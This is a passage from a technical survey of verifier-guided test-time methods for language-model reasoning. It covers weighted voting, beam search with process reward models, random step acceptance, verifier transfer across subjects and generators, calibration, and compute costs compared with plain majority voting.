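Weaver closed about 70% of the gap between plain voting and coverage. It averaged 87.7% across all the tasks, about one point above OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average gain of 13.5% over plain voting and 17.1% over an unweighted average of the verifiers' scores. The unweighted average therefore did worse overall than plain voting, which suggests that the weights matter more than the number of verifiers.

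The Weaver paper also tested weights learned from the correct answers. With labels for every response, weighting beat the unweighted average by up to 11.2 points. With labels for only 1% of the data, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average. Weaver is useful mostly because it avoids that loss when labels are scarce.

Individually, these verifiers judged GPQA Diamond responses correctly 43% to 62% of the time. When 20 or more agreed, their joint decision was right 91% of the time, compared with 48% when they were evenly split.

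However, Weaver's estimates assume that verifiers make independent mistakes given the true label. Two verifiers that make the same mistakes agree often, so the method overrates both. On the wrong MATH-500 answers that six of Iyengar's eight judges accepted, agreement would count in favor of the wrong answer. Weights can correct for verifiers that are unreliable in general, but not for a specific error that nearly all of them miss.

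Iyengar's test of Weaver's released scores gave mixed results. Choosing the highest-scored answer reached 86% to 93% on MATH-500, well above the roughly 81% from accept-or-reject judges. On GPQA it reached only about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge and hard to reconcile with Weaver's 72.1%. Iyengar used answers from Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 3.3, and 646 GPQA questions instead of the 198 in the Diamond subset, but it isn't clear that these differences explain such a large gap. An ensemble's gain on one set of questions may not carry over to a similar set.

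### Choosing steps while the chain is being written

A program can also use the verifier to steer the generator while it writes the chains, most simply with *beam search*. The program keeps $k$ unfinished chains and has the generator write $k$ possible next steps for each. The verifier scores all $k^2$ candidates, the program keeps the best $k$, and the process repeats until the chains are complete.

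This applies the "highest score wins" rule at every step, so a chain of ten steps gives the verifier's mistakes ten chances to affect the result. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, analyse a single choice of this kind. One of $n$ candidates is correct, its true quality is higher than the others' by $\Delta$, and every score contains random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest-scored wrong candidate gets a bonus from luck of about

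$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$$

Setting the bonus equal to the real advantage gives the largest useful number of candidates:

$$\hat{n} = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

If the advantage is twice the noise, $\hat{n}$ is about 8, which allows a beam width of 2. If it is three times the noise, $\hat{n}$ is about 91 and the width is 9, so a modest improvement in the verifier can allow a much wider search.

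The model makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that only one candidate is correct, no matter how many the generator produces. If the number of correct candidates grew along with the number of wrong ones, and the noise were the same for both, the highest scores would increasingly belong to correct candidates. A decline would then require another cause, such as a type of wrong step that the verifier consistently scores too high.

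Dalal and colleagues tested three generators with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. Widening the beam from 1 to 4 with a process verifier trained by the Math-Shepherd method raised scores by 3.4 points for Qwen2.5, 6.2 for Llama 3.1 and 8.9 for Mistral. When the generator's own confidence replaced the verifier, the score barely changed for Qwen2.5 and fell by 5.4 points for Llama 3.1 and 3.9 for Mistral. Wider beams required too much compute to test, so these results don't show where the verifier would stop helping.

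Fadeeva and colleagues found that widening a beam search on step scores eventually made results worse outside the verifier's own domain. They raised the beam width from 1 to 8 on samples of 100 problems, using a 1.5B Qwen2.5-Math generator and the 7B process verifier for mathematics. The search stayed competitive on MATH, which supplied the verifier's training problems, but got worse from a width of about 5 on OlympiadBench and about 3 on ScienceQA.

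One OlympiadBench problem defines a sequence in which each number is twice the previous one plus 1, and the solution needs an argument about prime numbers. Beam search kept choosing steps that calculated more of the sequence, as far as the twenty-first term, and never reached the argument. Each of these steps was correct and the verifier scored it at about 1.000, so the search favoured correct steps over progress towards a solution.

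Beam search also makes the chains more alike. Fadeeva and colleagues measured diversity as 1 minus the average overlap in wording between pairs of chains. On OlympiadBench, diversity was 0.55 for independent chains and 0.18 for beam search, and coverage fell from 46% to 43%. A final vote is less useful when the chains are near copies, because they tend to share their errors.

### Accepting steps at random

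Their own method, Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency, uses the verifier to make good steps more likely without always taking the best one. For each step, the program does the following:

1. The generator writes one candidate step. The process verifier estimates the probability $V$ that the step is correct, and a second trained model estimates the probability $Q$ that the chain will go on to reach the correct answer.
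2. The program accepts the step with probability $(VQ)^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the scores count. If it rejects the step, the generator writes another.
3. After five rejections, the program picks one of the five at random, with better odds for higher scores.

The program writes five chains in this way, independently of one another, and takes a plain vote on their answers.

If two candidates are equally likely to come from the generator, but one has $VQ = 0.72$ and the other $VQ = 0.45$, the program accepts the first 1.6 times as often as the second with $\alpha = 1$ and about 10 times as often with $\alpha = 5$. Beam search with room for only one would always take the first. Random acceptance leaves some on other paths, so an overrated step doesn't end up in all five chains.

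The table shows accuracy with the same generator and verifier, averaged over five runs. Beam search used a width of 5 and only step scores, and the last row used $\alpha = 10$.

| Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | ScienceQA | CommonsenseQA | Knights and Knaves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain, no verifier | 70.6% | 33.6% | 56.0% | 35.1% | 44.2% | 47.9% |
| Beam search, best chain | 77.4% | 38.5% | 44.8% | 31.1% | 38.0% | 46.0% |
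| Beam search, then a vote | 78.4% | 41.1% | 62.1% | 46.7% | 56.6% | 57.0% |
| Random acceptance, then a vote | 81.1% | 45.0% | 70.3% | 54.5% | 64.5% | 63.1% |

On the three tasks outside mathematics, returning the best chain from beam search did worse than a single chain with no verifier. Voting among the surviving chains instead raised the average by 11 points, but this was only slightly better than a plain vote over 25 ordinary chains, which averaged 56.2% and used about a quarter fewer generated tokens.

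The last row also benefits from the second model, $Q$. Without it, random acceptance averaged 61.8%, still 4.8 points above beam search with a vote. Both methods in that comparison use the same step scores and final vote, so the difference comes from how they choose steps. Giving beam search both scores raised its average with a vote to 60.8%, so a progress score also fixes part of beam search's problem.

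When Fadeeva and colleagues added random noise to the scores, the method lost comparatively little accuracy, especially on ScienceQA, where beam search lost more. But random noise is an easier test than a blind spot in the verifier, which would raise the score of the same wrong step in every chain.

A large $\alpha$ magnifies the verifier's errors, which brings back some of the trouble with beam search. If the verifier overrates a wrong step by a factor of 1.2, the program accepts it 1.2 times too often with $\alpha = 1$ and about 6 times too often with $\alpha = 10$. In tests on 100 problems per task, accuracy usually peaked at an $\alpha$ of 3 to 5, although 10 gave the best average in the main experiment. With $\alpha = 10$, the program rejected all five candidates on two thirds of steps and chose those steps by the fallback rule.

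Random acceptance also can't correct for a verifier that gives higher scores to the wrong kind of reasoning. On the ScienceQA question about dictionary guide words, the verifier gave higher scores to steps that compared the meanings of the words, and the guided chain used those steps and reached the wrong answer.

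## When the task, the generator or the answer format changes

A verifier learns to separate right from wrong chains in its training data. If those chains all come from one generator and one kind of problem, the verifier can do well by recognising the mistakes that generator makes on those problems. With a new subject or generator, those mistakes may become rare, and the training data may contain few examples of the new ones.

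A verifier may be trained on only a narrow range of mistakes. In a manual inspection of wrong chains that code-davinci-002 wrote for GSM8K, Li and colleagues found that 95% of the errors came from formulas that were set up incorrectly, for example with the wrong operator. This generator also often got division wrong, writing 10/3 = 3, and their verifier was good at giving such chains low scores. Detecting division errors helps little with a newer generator that divides correctly but misreads the question.

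### New subjects

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues tested two GPT-4-based verifiers on American AP exams, which cover introductory college courses, and on the AMC, an American school mathematics competition. These tests were newer than the generator's pretraining data. Both verifiers had been trained on the competition problems in MATH. Each picked one of 100 chains per problem, without a vote.

| Exam | Problems | Plain voting | Outcome verifier | Process verifier |
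|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | **86.7%** |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | **80.0%** |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | **86.7%** |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | **53.2%** |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | **72.9%** |

The process verifier beat plain voting on every exam. The outcome verifier fell below plain voting on all three AP exams, and was ahead overall only because of the AMC, the exam most like its training data. It trailed by about five problems in calculus and two each in chemistry and physics, so the subject-by-subject results are rough. Its advantage over plain voting was already small on MATH itself.

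Open process verifiers have transferred less well. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subject categories. One, Math-Shepherd, was trained on continuation labels, and the other, the Qwen verifier, was trained on the human labels in PRM800K. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 chains per question, and each chain's vote was weighted by its lowest step score. The table shows the gains over plain voting in percentage points.

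| Subject | Plain voting | Gain, Math-Shepherd | Gain, Qwen verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40% | +1.73 | +4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53% | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67% | +1.46 | +2.00 |
| Psychology | 61.60% | −0.13 | +0.67 |
| Law | 35.93% | +1.31 | +0.35 |
| History | 49.20% | +0.67 | +0.20 |
| Philosophy | 44.83% | −0.13 | +0.34 |
| All except mathematics | 56.61% | +0.40 | +0.71 |

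The verifiers still helped in physics and chemistry, probably because questions in those subjects often need calculation. With at most 150 questions per subject, the Qwen verifier's gain in law, history or philosophy is about half a question or less. Voting also limited the harm from poor verifier scores. When Zeng and colleagues picked the highest-scored chain instead, the mathematics verifiers did not beat plain voting even in subjects close to mathematics.

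Fadeeva and colleagues saw larger gains from a mathematics verifier on science and everyday-knowledge questions, but on school science it improved results for two generators and worsened them for the third. Transfer to a new subject therefore also depends on which model generated the chains.

Verifiers can also become less accurate on harder problems in the same subject. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared verifiers on the error-finding benchmark ProcessBench. From grade-school problems to the olympiad-level Omni-MATH, F1 scores fell from 70.8 to 21.0 for the process verifier Skywork-PRM-7B and from 68.2 to 44.3 for the Qwen verifier trained on PRM800K. Unfamiliarity explains only part of the drop, because olympiad solutions are harder for anyone to check. The score of GPT-4o, prompted to act as a checker,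 also fell from 79.2 to 53.5.

### Training on more subjects

The most direct remedy is to train the verifier on the subjects it will judge. Zeng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write chains for 5,750 MMLU-Pro questions kept separate from the test questions. A 70B Llama model then looked for the first bad step in each chain. Training a mathematics verifier on the resulting 84,098 labelled chains produced VersaPRM, which did better than the mathematics verifiers in every subject. In law, Zeng and colleagues report a gain of 7.9 points over plain voting, compared with 1.3 for the Qwen verifier, although its gain in the table above is only 0.35.

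To check whether VersaPRM had learned only the format of MMLU-Pro questions, Zeng and colleagues trained one verifier on just the mathematics part of the new data and another on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. The second verifier did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it, so the variety of subjects helped.

After checking chains from 30 questions by hand, the researchers estimated that about 75% of all the chains had correct labels. The 70B model was given the right answer and a definition of each kind of step. Without both, its agreement with the researchers on chains it had originally passed fell from 83% to 7%. Rahman and colleagues found that in mathematics, a labeller did slightly better without the answer. A labeller may need the answer more when it can't solve the questions itself.

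*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* compares outcome and process verifiers, each in a score-only and a generative version, all trained on the same 14 subject categories. Of the score-only verifiers, the process verifier beat the outcome verifier in mathematics with human step labels, but the two were about equal across the 14 categories with automatic step labels. On chains from five generators, the generative outcome verifier did best overall and the generative process verifier did worst.

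Generative verifiers also needed less variety in training. Training on one subject at a time sharply reduced the accuracy of verifiers that only output scores, but reduced that of generative verifiers modestly, if at all. The generative verifiers were also clearly better on separate medical and legal exams. A language model that writes its check in words can use what it already knows about medicine or law, while a newly added scoring layer has to learn from the labels.

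Retrieval is another option when retraining on every subject is impractical. Zhu and colleagues give the verifier solved questions similar to the new one, then steps similar to the one it must judge. A text-embedding model measures the similarity. The steps come only from solutions to similar questions, because $p$ might be a prime number in one problem and a probability in another. Retrieving both questions and steps raised the average F1 score on ProcessBench from 59.9 to 65.8, while retrieving only questions raised it to 65.0. These scores measure how well a verifier finds errors, so the effect on a vote could be smaller.

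### New generators and fixed thresholds

A new generator can make a verifier's scores too high or too low even if the verifier ranks chains as well as before. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the training chains were correct, the new generator is correct with probability $\pi'$, and the scores of right and wrong chains otherwise keep the same distributions. If a score $s$ was calibrated in training, Bayes' rule gives the new probability $s'$ that the chain is correct:

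$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

The table shows the result for a verifier trained on equal numbers of right and wrong chains.

| Verifier score | Chance correct, generator right 10% of the time | Chance correct, generator right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 14% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 31% | 94% |

A developer who wants to keep chains that are more likely right than wrong would set a threshold of 0.5 on the training data. The threshold should be 0.9 for the weak generator, because 0.5 accepts far too many wrong chains, and 0.2 for the strong one, because 0.5 rejects many chains that are probably right.

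This kind of shift doesn't change how the chains rank, so it doesn't affect best-of-N or filters that keep a fixed number of chains. With log-odds weights, it adds the same amount to every chain's weight, 1.39 for the strong generator and −2.20 for the weak one. This may be one reason the best zero point varied between generators in Kuang and colleagues' tests.

The distributions can also change because generators write differently. Zhu and colleagues give the example of finding the largest of five numbers from their pairwise sums. GPT-4o analysed the sums and calculated, a 72B Qwen model solved equations, and a 1.5B Qwen model tried cases in a short chain. A verifier trained on one style may give low scores to sound steps in another. The formula cannot correct for this, so the developer has to measure the effect on labelled chains from the new generator.

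### Long chains from reasoning models

Many verifiers were trained on solutions with only a few steps, while reasoning models write much longer chains and often correct themselves along the way. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* found that, on average, 27% of the reasoning in such chains was redundant. A process verifier has to score those redundant steps too.

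Length gives a process verifier more chances to reject a sound chain. If it wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, it rejects a correct chain of 10 steps 18% of the time and one of 100 steps 87% of the time. Multiplying the step scores has a similar problem. If the logarithm of each score has an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, the logarithm of the product over $T$ steps has an error with variance

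$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\right) = T\sigma^2$$

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* proves that the expected squared error in the logarithm of a process verifier's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, even if the step errors are somewhat correlated. For an outcome verifier, which gives one score to the whole chain, the bound on this error doesn't depend on the chain's length.

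Process verifiers also learn to treat every step after the first mistake as wrong, because their training labels usually stop there. This is a problem when a chain recovers from its mistake. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of chains contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, and process verifiers were particularly poor at predicting the final result of these chains. Increasing verifier size from 1.5B to 7B improved these predictions for outcome verifiers but worsened them for process verifiers. But some of these chains reach the right answer by luck, without correcting the mistake, so rejecting them isn't always wrong.

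The outcome verifiers could have done well by remembering the answers. To test this, the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other chains and kept the final step. This made the verifiers much less accurate, so they relied on the reasoning.

Filtering the training data can worsen the mismatch in length between training and test chains. The researchers kept a written check for the generative process verifier only if its step verdicts matched the labels, which happened less often for long chains. This left 94,156 checks, compared with 171,780 for the generative outcome verifier, and the remaining chains were shorter than those in the test. The gain over plain voting was smaller in subjects where the mismatch was greater, with a correlation of −0.625. This correlation is based on only 14 subject categories, and longer chains may also reflect harder problems.

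Verifiers trained on shorter chains can still help reasoning models. Zeng and colleagues excluded chains longer than 2,048 tokens from VersaPRM's training data. On law questions with 16 chains from DeepSeek-R1, a vote weighted by VersaPRM was slightly better than both plain voting and a vote weighted by a mathematics verifier.

Kim and colleagues found a clearer benefit with 64 chains per problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Choosing the chain that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored highest gave the correct answer on 55.2% of AMC 12 problems, and plain voting was the least accurate method on every benchmark they tried. Using the same scores in a weighted vote was less accurate than choosing the top-scored chain on every benchmark. In one example with another scorer, the only correct chain had the highest score but lost the weighted vote because no other chain reached the same answer. This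 is probably common when a weak generator attempts hard problems.

Kim and colleagues' joint verifier raised accuracy on AMC 12 to 58.7%. It depends on the generator's hidden states, so each new generator needs its own version. The version trained on chains from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had a Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, so lower is better) of 0.057 on MATH, compared with 0.132 for the best verifier that read one chain at a time.

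### Lucky guesses in multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions let a generator reach the right answer without knowing it. Althoubi estimates how often this happens by assuming that the generator knows the answer to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. If the chance of guessing right is $c$, the accuracy is $a = K + (1-K)c$, and the share of right answers that are guesses is

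$$\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a} = \frac{c\,(1-a)}{a\,(1-c)}$$

| Options per question | Lucky share at 50% accuracy | Lucky share at 70% accuracy | Lucky share at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 43% | 11% |
| 4 | 33% | 14% | 4% |
| 10 | 11% | 5% | 1% |

Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of its readable answers to the four-option questions of GPQA Diamond. If each answer was either worked out correctly or guessed at random from the four options, 53% of its right answers were guesses. More than half of the positive labels used to train an outcome verifier on those chains would then go to lucky guesses. Generators can often rule out an option or two before guessing, so the number of right answers that depend partly on luck may be higher.

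Correct and incorrect guesses contain the same kind of reasoning but have opposite labels. The best score for a guessed chain is therefore its chance of being right, which is 0.25 with four options. Guesses spread evenly across the options add the same weight to each, so they don't change which one wins. But if the generator favours one option, 12 guesses for it have a total weight of 3.0, more than the 2.7 from three sound chains scored 0.9 each. With only two options, every wrong chain gives the same wrong answer, so the collision index is always 1 and the wrong votes can't be divided among several answers.

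Li and colleagues attribute DiVeRSe's weaker results on questions about everyday knowledge to lucky guesses. CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA didn't have enough worked examples for the varied prompts, so the researchers had the generator write reasoning for questions with known answers and kept the chains that reached the right answer. Some of these examples had invalid reasoning, which was more likely on StrategyQA, where a guess is right half the time.

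As evidence, they compare DiVeRSe with plain voting by PaLM-540B, which scored 0.8 points higher on CommonsenseQA and 3.0 points higher on StrategyQA. The larger gap on StrategyQA fits their explanation, but PaLM is a different generator, so the comparison can't show whether bad examples or a difference in knowledge caused it. DiVeRSe's gain over plain voting with the same generator was also smaller on StrategyQA than on CommonsenseQA.

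A chain is less likely to reach the right answer by luck in free-form arithmetic than in multiple choice. Li and colleagues inspected three chains for each of 100 GSM8K questions on which all three had the right answer, and found no wrong intermediate steps. When only multiple-choice data are available, the table suggests using questions with more options and questions that the generator usually gets right. Labels on the reasoning also help, provided that the labeller doesn't accept a bad chain because its answer is right.

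A change of format can also break the program that matches answers. In Althoubi's tests, about 7% of Gemma-3-12B's answers on GPQA Diamond matched none of the options, for example because the model gave a calculated value. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of bad matching on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. With a small scorer and a weighted vote, accuracy was 32.1% with their usual symbolic matching, 30.1% with a text-similarity check that was right 89.4% of the time, and 24.6% with random matching. With their joint verifier, retrained for each kind of matching, accuracy fell only from 34.8% to 33.6%.

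### Confidence signals from the generator

A developer without a suitable verifier might use the generator's own confidence instead. Althoubi tested this in September 2026 with eight open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and eight chains per problem. Althoubi weighted the votes by each of six signals and by a combination of all six fitted to MATH-500. The signals included the probability of the answer tokens, the length of the chain, the agreement between chains and the number of hedging words such as "maybe". Using these seven methods with each model on five benchmarks gave 280 combinations.

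In none of the 280 comparisons did the weighted vote significantly beat plain voting after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, only five looked significant at the 5% level, while about 14 would be expected to by chance. However, the tests had few disagreements to measure, because the two methods chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. A gain of a fraction of a point is therefore still possible, but it would have little practical value.

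The fitted combination also did not transfer to other benchmarks. Althoubi compared it with simple agreement between chains by AUROC, the probability that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. Averaged over all five benchmarks, including the one used for fitting, the combination scored 0.0118 higher. On the other four it scored 0.0003 lower, and it did worse than simple agreement for five of the eight models.

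The meaning of a signal can even reverse. In the fitted combination, a higher probability for the answer tokens counted in favour of the answer when Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode was off but against it when reasoning was on, although the model's weights were the same. Answer format also had a large effect. The AUROC of chain length was between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple choice (0.5 is no better than chance).

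These methods are mostly not separately trained verifiers, so the result doesn't show that verifiers fail. A verifier can add knowledge from its own training that the generator's confidence lacks. Althoubi also scored the chains with an external reward model, but left it out of the 280 combinations and reports no result for it. The methods only weighted votes and did not filter chains, and eight chains is a small sample. In Fadeeva and colleagues' tests, a 7B process verifier improved the vote on mathematics for all three generators. Verifiers, like other scorers, probably still need to be tested on the decisions they will make, with the generator and the kind of question they will face.

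### Recalibrating on labelled chains

A scorer can keep most of its ranking ability when the generator changes but still give badly wrong probabilities. Althoubi fitted the six-signal combination to Gemma-3 models and applied it to Olmo-3 models, where its AUROC was 0.837, compared with 0.870 for a combination fitted to Olmo-3. Its calibration error, the average gap between the predicted and actual share of right answers, was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for the combination fitted to Olmo-3. A combination fitted to Qwen3 models also had an error of 0.097 on Olmo-3, so the calibration error on a new generator is hard to predict without labelled data.

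Developers usually adjust a verifier's scores for a new generator using a labelled sample of that generator's chains. *Know What You Don't Know* describes a way to build such a sample for process verifiers. The generator writes eight chains for each question, then eight continuations from each step. The share of continuations that reach the correct answer becomes the step's target for fine-tuning the verifier. With ten steps per chain, this takes 640 continuations per question. A developer who only needs scores for finished chains can check the final answers instead.

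*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) uses the verifier's hidden states to estimate a range for the chance of success instead of a single number. On MATH-500 and the harder AIME problems, this substantially improved calibration for verifiers that already ranked chains reliably, and it generally improved best-of-N selection when the number of chains varied with the estimated difficulty. Reliable ranking matters because rescaling the scores without changing their order can't help a verifier that puts the wrong chain first.

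A verifier can sometimes stay calibrated when the generator changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge calibrated once on answers from four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and then used to train a fifth, Qwen3-1.7B, by reinforcement learning. On 25,600 of Qwen3-1.7B's answers, the judge's calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same underlying model and calibrated on the same answers. The judge supplied training rewards rather than vote weights, but the result suggests that how a verifier produces its score affects how well the score transfers.

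A small sample is enough to catch a serious failure. If a developer checks 100 accepted chains, each from a different question, and 80 are right, the true share is probably between 71% and 87%. A sample of this size would easily reveal a threshold whose accepted chains are right only a third of the time, but choosing between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 may require many more labels.

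## What verification costs compared with more samples

Most published comparisons give plain voting and voting with a verifier the same number of chains. This isolates the effect of the scores but ignores the computation needed to produce them. A large verifier can need several times as much computation as a small generator, and a developer could use that computation to sample more chains instead. To help with this choice, a comparison has to give both methods the same total amount of computation.

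### Counting the computation

A language model with $P$ parameters performs about $2P$ arithmetic operations for each token it reads or writes. Researchers call these floating-point operations, or FLOPs, and a TFLOP is a trillion of them. If the generator has $G$ parameters, the verifier has $R$ and a chain has $L$ tokens, the cost of a scored chain relative to an unscored one is

$$\frac{2GL + 2RL}{2GL} = 1 + \frac{R}{G}$$

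If a verifier reads the chain without generating text, the compute for scoring and for generation both grow in proportion to the chain's length, so their ratio depends on the sizes of the two models. With a 1.5B generator and a 7B verifier, generating and scoring one chain takes as much compute as generating 5.7 unscored chains. With a 70B generator, the same verifier would add 10% to the compute per chain.

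A verifier usually adds less delay than its FLOPs suggest, because it can process a finished chain in a single pass, while a generator has to produce the chain one token at a time. But it also needs memory for a second model.

### Five scored chains or 25 plain votes

In November 2026, Fadeeva and colleagues estimated the compute used by three small generators with the same 7B process verifier. The table shows average accuracy over their five tasks, with the estimated TFLOPs per problem in brackets.

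| Generator | Plain, 5 chains | Weighted, 5 chains | Plain, 25 chains | Weighted, 25 chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.0% (9.1) | 54.5% (52.0) | 56.2% (44.6) | 59.4% (253.1) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.9% (18.9) | 44.9% (62.5) | 54.2% (92.3) | 55.3% (307.1) |
| Gemma3 4B | 64.7% (35.3) | 66.9% (96.9) | 67.0% (173.4) | 70.2% (476.7) |

With five Qwen chains, the verifier seems to add 1.5 points of accuracy. But generating and scoring those five chains takes more compute than a plain vote over 25 chains, which was 1.7 points more accurate. The compute estimates are for MATH problems only, though the ratios should be similar on the other tasks because chain length cancels out. On MATH, which supplied the verifier's training problems, the five scored chains were more accurate than the plain vote, at 78.0% to 76.5%.

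The weighted vote over 25 chains was the most accurate option for the Qwen generator, but the same budget would cover a plain vote over about 142 chains, which Fadeeva and colleagues did not test. Plain voting gained 3.2 points when the number of chains rose from 5 to 25, and it would need another 3.2 to match the weighted vote. Whether it could depends on how soon its accuracy levels off as chains are added.

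A verifier is a better use of computation when it is small compared with the generator and when extra votes have nearly stopped helping. For Llama, a scored chain takes 3.3 times as much computation as a plain one, so five scored chains take about two thirds as much as 25 plain votes. They were also 9 points less accurate, because Llama gained so much from extra votes. Gemma gained only 2.3 points from the 20 extra votes, and its five scored chains came within 0.1 points of the accuracy of 25 plain votes while using 56% of the computation.

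A tiny verifier takes little compute but may not improve accuracy. ReProbe increased the compute for a Qwen chain by about 1%, but with five chains the weighted and plain votes both averaged 50.8% accuracy.

Using the verifier while the chains are being written can be a better use of a large compute budget. At its mildest setting, Fadeeva and colleagues' random-acceptance method averaged 59.5% accuracy with Qwen using 194.5 TFLOPs, which is about as accurate as the 25-chain weighted vote with 23% less computation. Its most accurate setting reached 63.1% using 290.2 TFLOPs. Beam search followed by a vote used 340.1 TFLOPs, more than seven times as much as a plain vote over 25 chains, and was barely more accurate than that vote.

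The compute estimates for random acceptance count the first 24 layers of its two scoring models only once, because those layers are identical. The researchers ran the two models separately, however, and counting both in full would raise the estimate of 290.2 TFLOPs to about 470.

### When the verifier writes out its checks

Generative verifiers cost more because they write a check in words, often many times per chain. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared them with plain voting at equal computation. The same model wrote the chains and the checks, so its size cancels. If a check is $\lambda$ times as long as a chain, then $S$ chains with $V$ checks each cost as much as this number of plain chains:

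$$C = S\,(1 + \lambda V)$$

Their main test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems, with a fine-tuned copy of the model as the verifier. They allowed 2,048 tokens for a check and 1,024 for a chain, so they set $\lambda = 2$. With 32 checks per chain, one verified chain takes as much compute as 65 plain chains.

Best-of-N with this verifier matched plain voting with a quarter as many chains. But when the checks are also counted, it needed 8 times as much computation to match plain voting, and 128 times as much for a gain of 3.8%. The pattern was similar for other models and tasks.

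| Model | Task | Computation to match plain voting | Best reported gain | Computation for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned verifier | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned verifier | AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned verifier | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted verifier | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted verifier | GPQA Diamond | Not reported | 2.5% | 256× |
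| QwQ-32B, prompted verifier | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Some of these gains were measured on very few questions. The GPQA test had 64, so a gain of 2.5% is fewer than two questions. The method returned the single best-scored chain, and a weighted vote might have done as well with fewer checks.

Even at these large multiples, verification can be a better use of computation than more votes. Plain voting on MATH levelled off at around 128 chains, and after that only verification still raised accuracy. It helped most on the hardest MATH problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30%. A developer with a small compute budget should therefore sample more chains first, and consider written checks once the vote stops improving.

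Chain length affects $\lambda$. If chains become longer while checks stay the same length, each check takes less computation relative to a chain. But a check that works through every step grows with the chain, and for the reasoning model QwQ-32B the researchers allowed equal lengths for both. Better checks also reduce the computation needed. For the 8B Llama model, the fine-tuned verifier needed up to 16 times less computation than one that was only prompted to reach the same accuracy.

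Singhi and colleagues also measured how best to divide a growing compute budget $C$ between generating chains and checking them. For the 8B Llama model on MATH, the best number of chains grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of checks per chain as $C^{0.39}$. Ten times the budget therefore calls for about 3.7 times as many chains and 2.5 times as many checks per chain. The exponents were 0.75 and 0.32 for the 7B Qwen model, and 0.69 and 0.43 for the 70B Llama model. Chains should grow faster than checks per chain for all three models, but the rates differ by model.

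### A verifier that reuses the generator's work

Much of a verifier's computation goes into reading chains that the generator has already processed. Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*, avoid this in a system for mobile devices. The system follows each chain with a short question asking whether the solution is correct. The generator processes the question using the KV cache, its stored intermediate results for the chain. A single added layer then turns the last token's internal vector into a score between 0 and 1, which weights the chain's vote.

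The researchers trained this layer on 16 chains, labelled by final answer, for each of about 7,300 MATH training questions. The generator was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with weights compressed to 4 bits each. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, averaged over 20 random draws from a pool of 16 chains.

| Chains | Plain voting | Weighted vote | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.0% | 72.7% | +2.7 |
| 4 | 75.1% | 76.1% | +1.0 |
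| 6 | 76.6% | 77.5% | +0.9 |
| 8 | 77.5% | 78.2% | +0.7 |

The gain is largest with two chains because plain voting can't use the second one. If each chain is right with probability $p$ and the program breaks ties at random, the vote is right with probability

$$p^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2p(1-p) = p$$

A plain vote over two chains is only as accurate as a single chain, which was 69.9% in the test. A verifier can do better by choosing the more plausible chain when the two disagree. With more chains there are fewer ties, and the verifier's advantage shrinks. Weighted voting with six chains was as accurate as plain voting with eight, so at that point the verifier reduced the number of chains needed by about a quarter.

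Extra chains run in parallel also add little delay on a phone, despite the FLOPs they require. Much of the time needed to generate a token goes into loading the model's weights from memory, and one load serves all the chains. Many phones couldn't hold the weights of a separate 7B verifier in memory alongside the generator's. The test covers only mathematics, the subject of the verifier's training data, so it doesn't show whether such a small addition would help in other subjects.

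### Ranking answers by simple features

A program can also learn to rank the candidate answers without any large verifier. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, train a set of small decision trees to put correct answers above wrong ones. For each distinct answer, the trees receive five numbers:

- the length of the answer in characters;
- its number of votes divided by the number for the most common answer;
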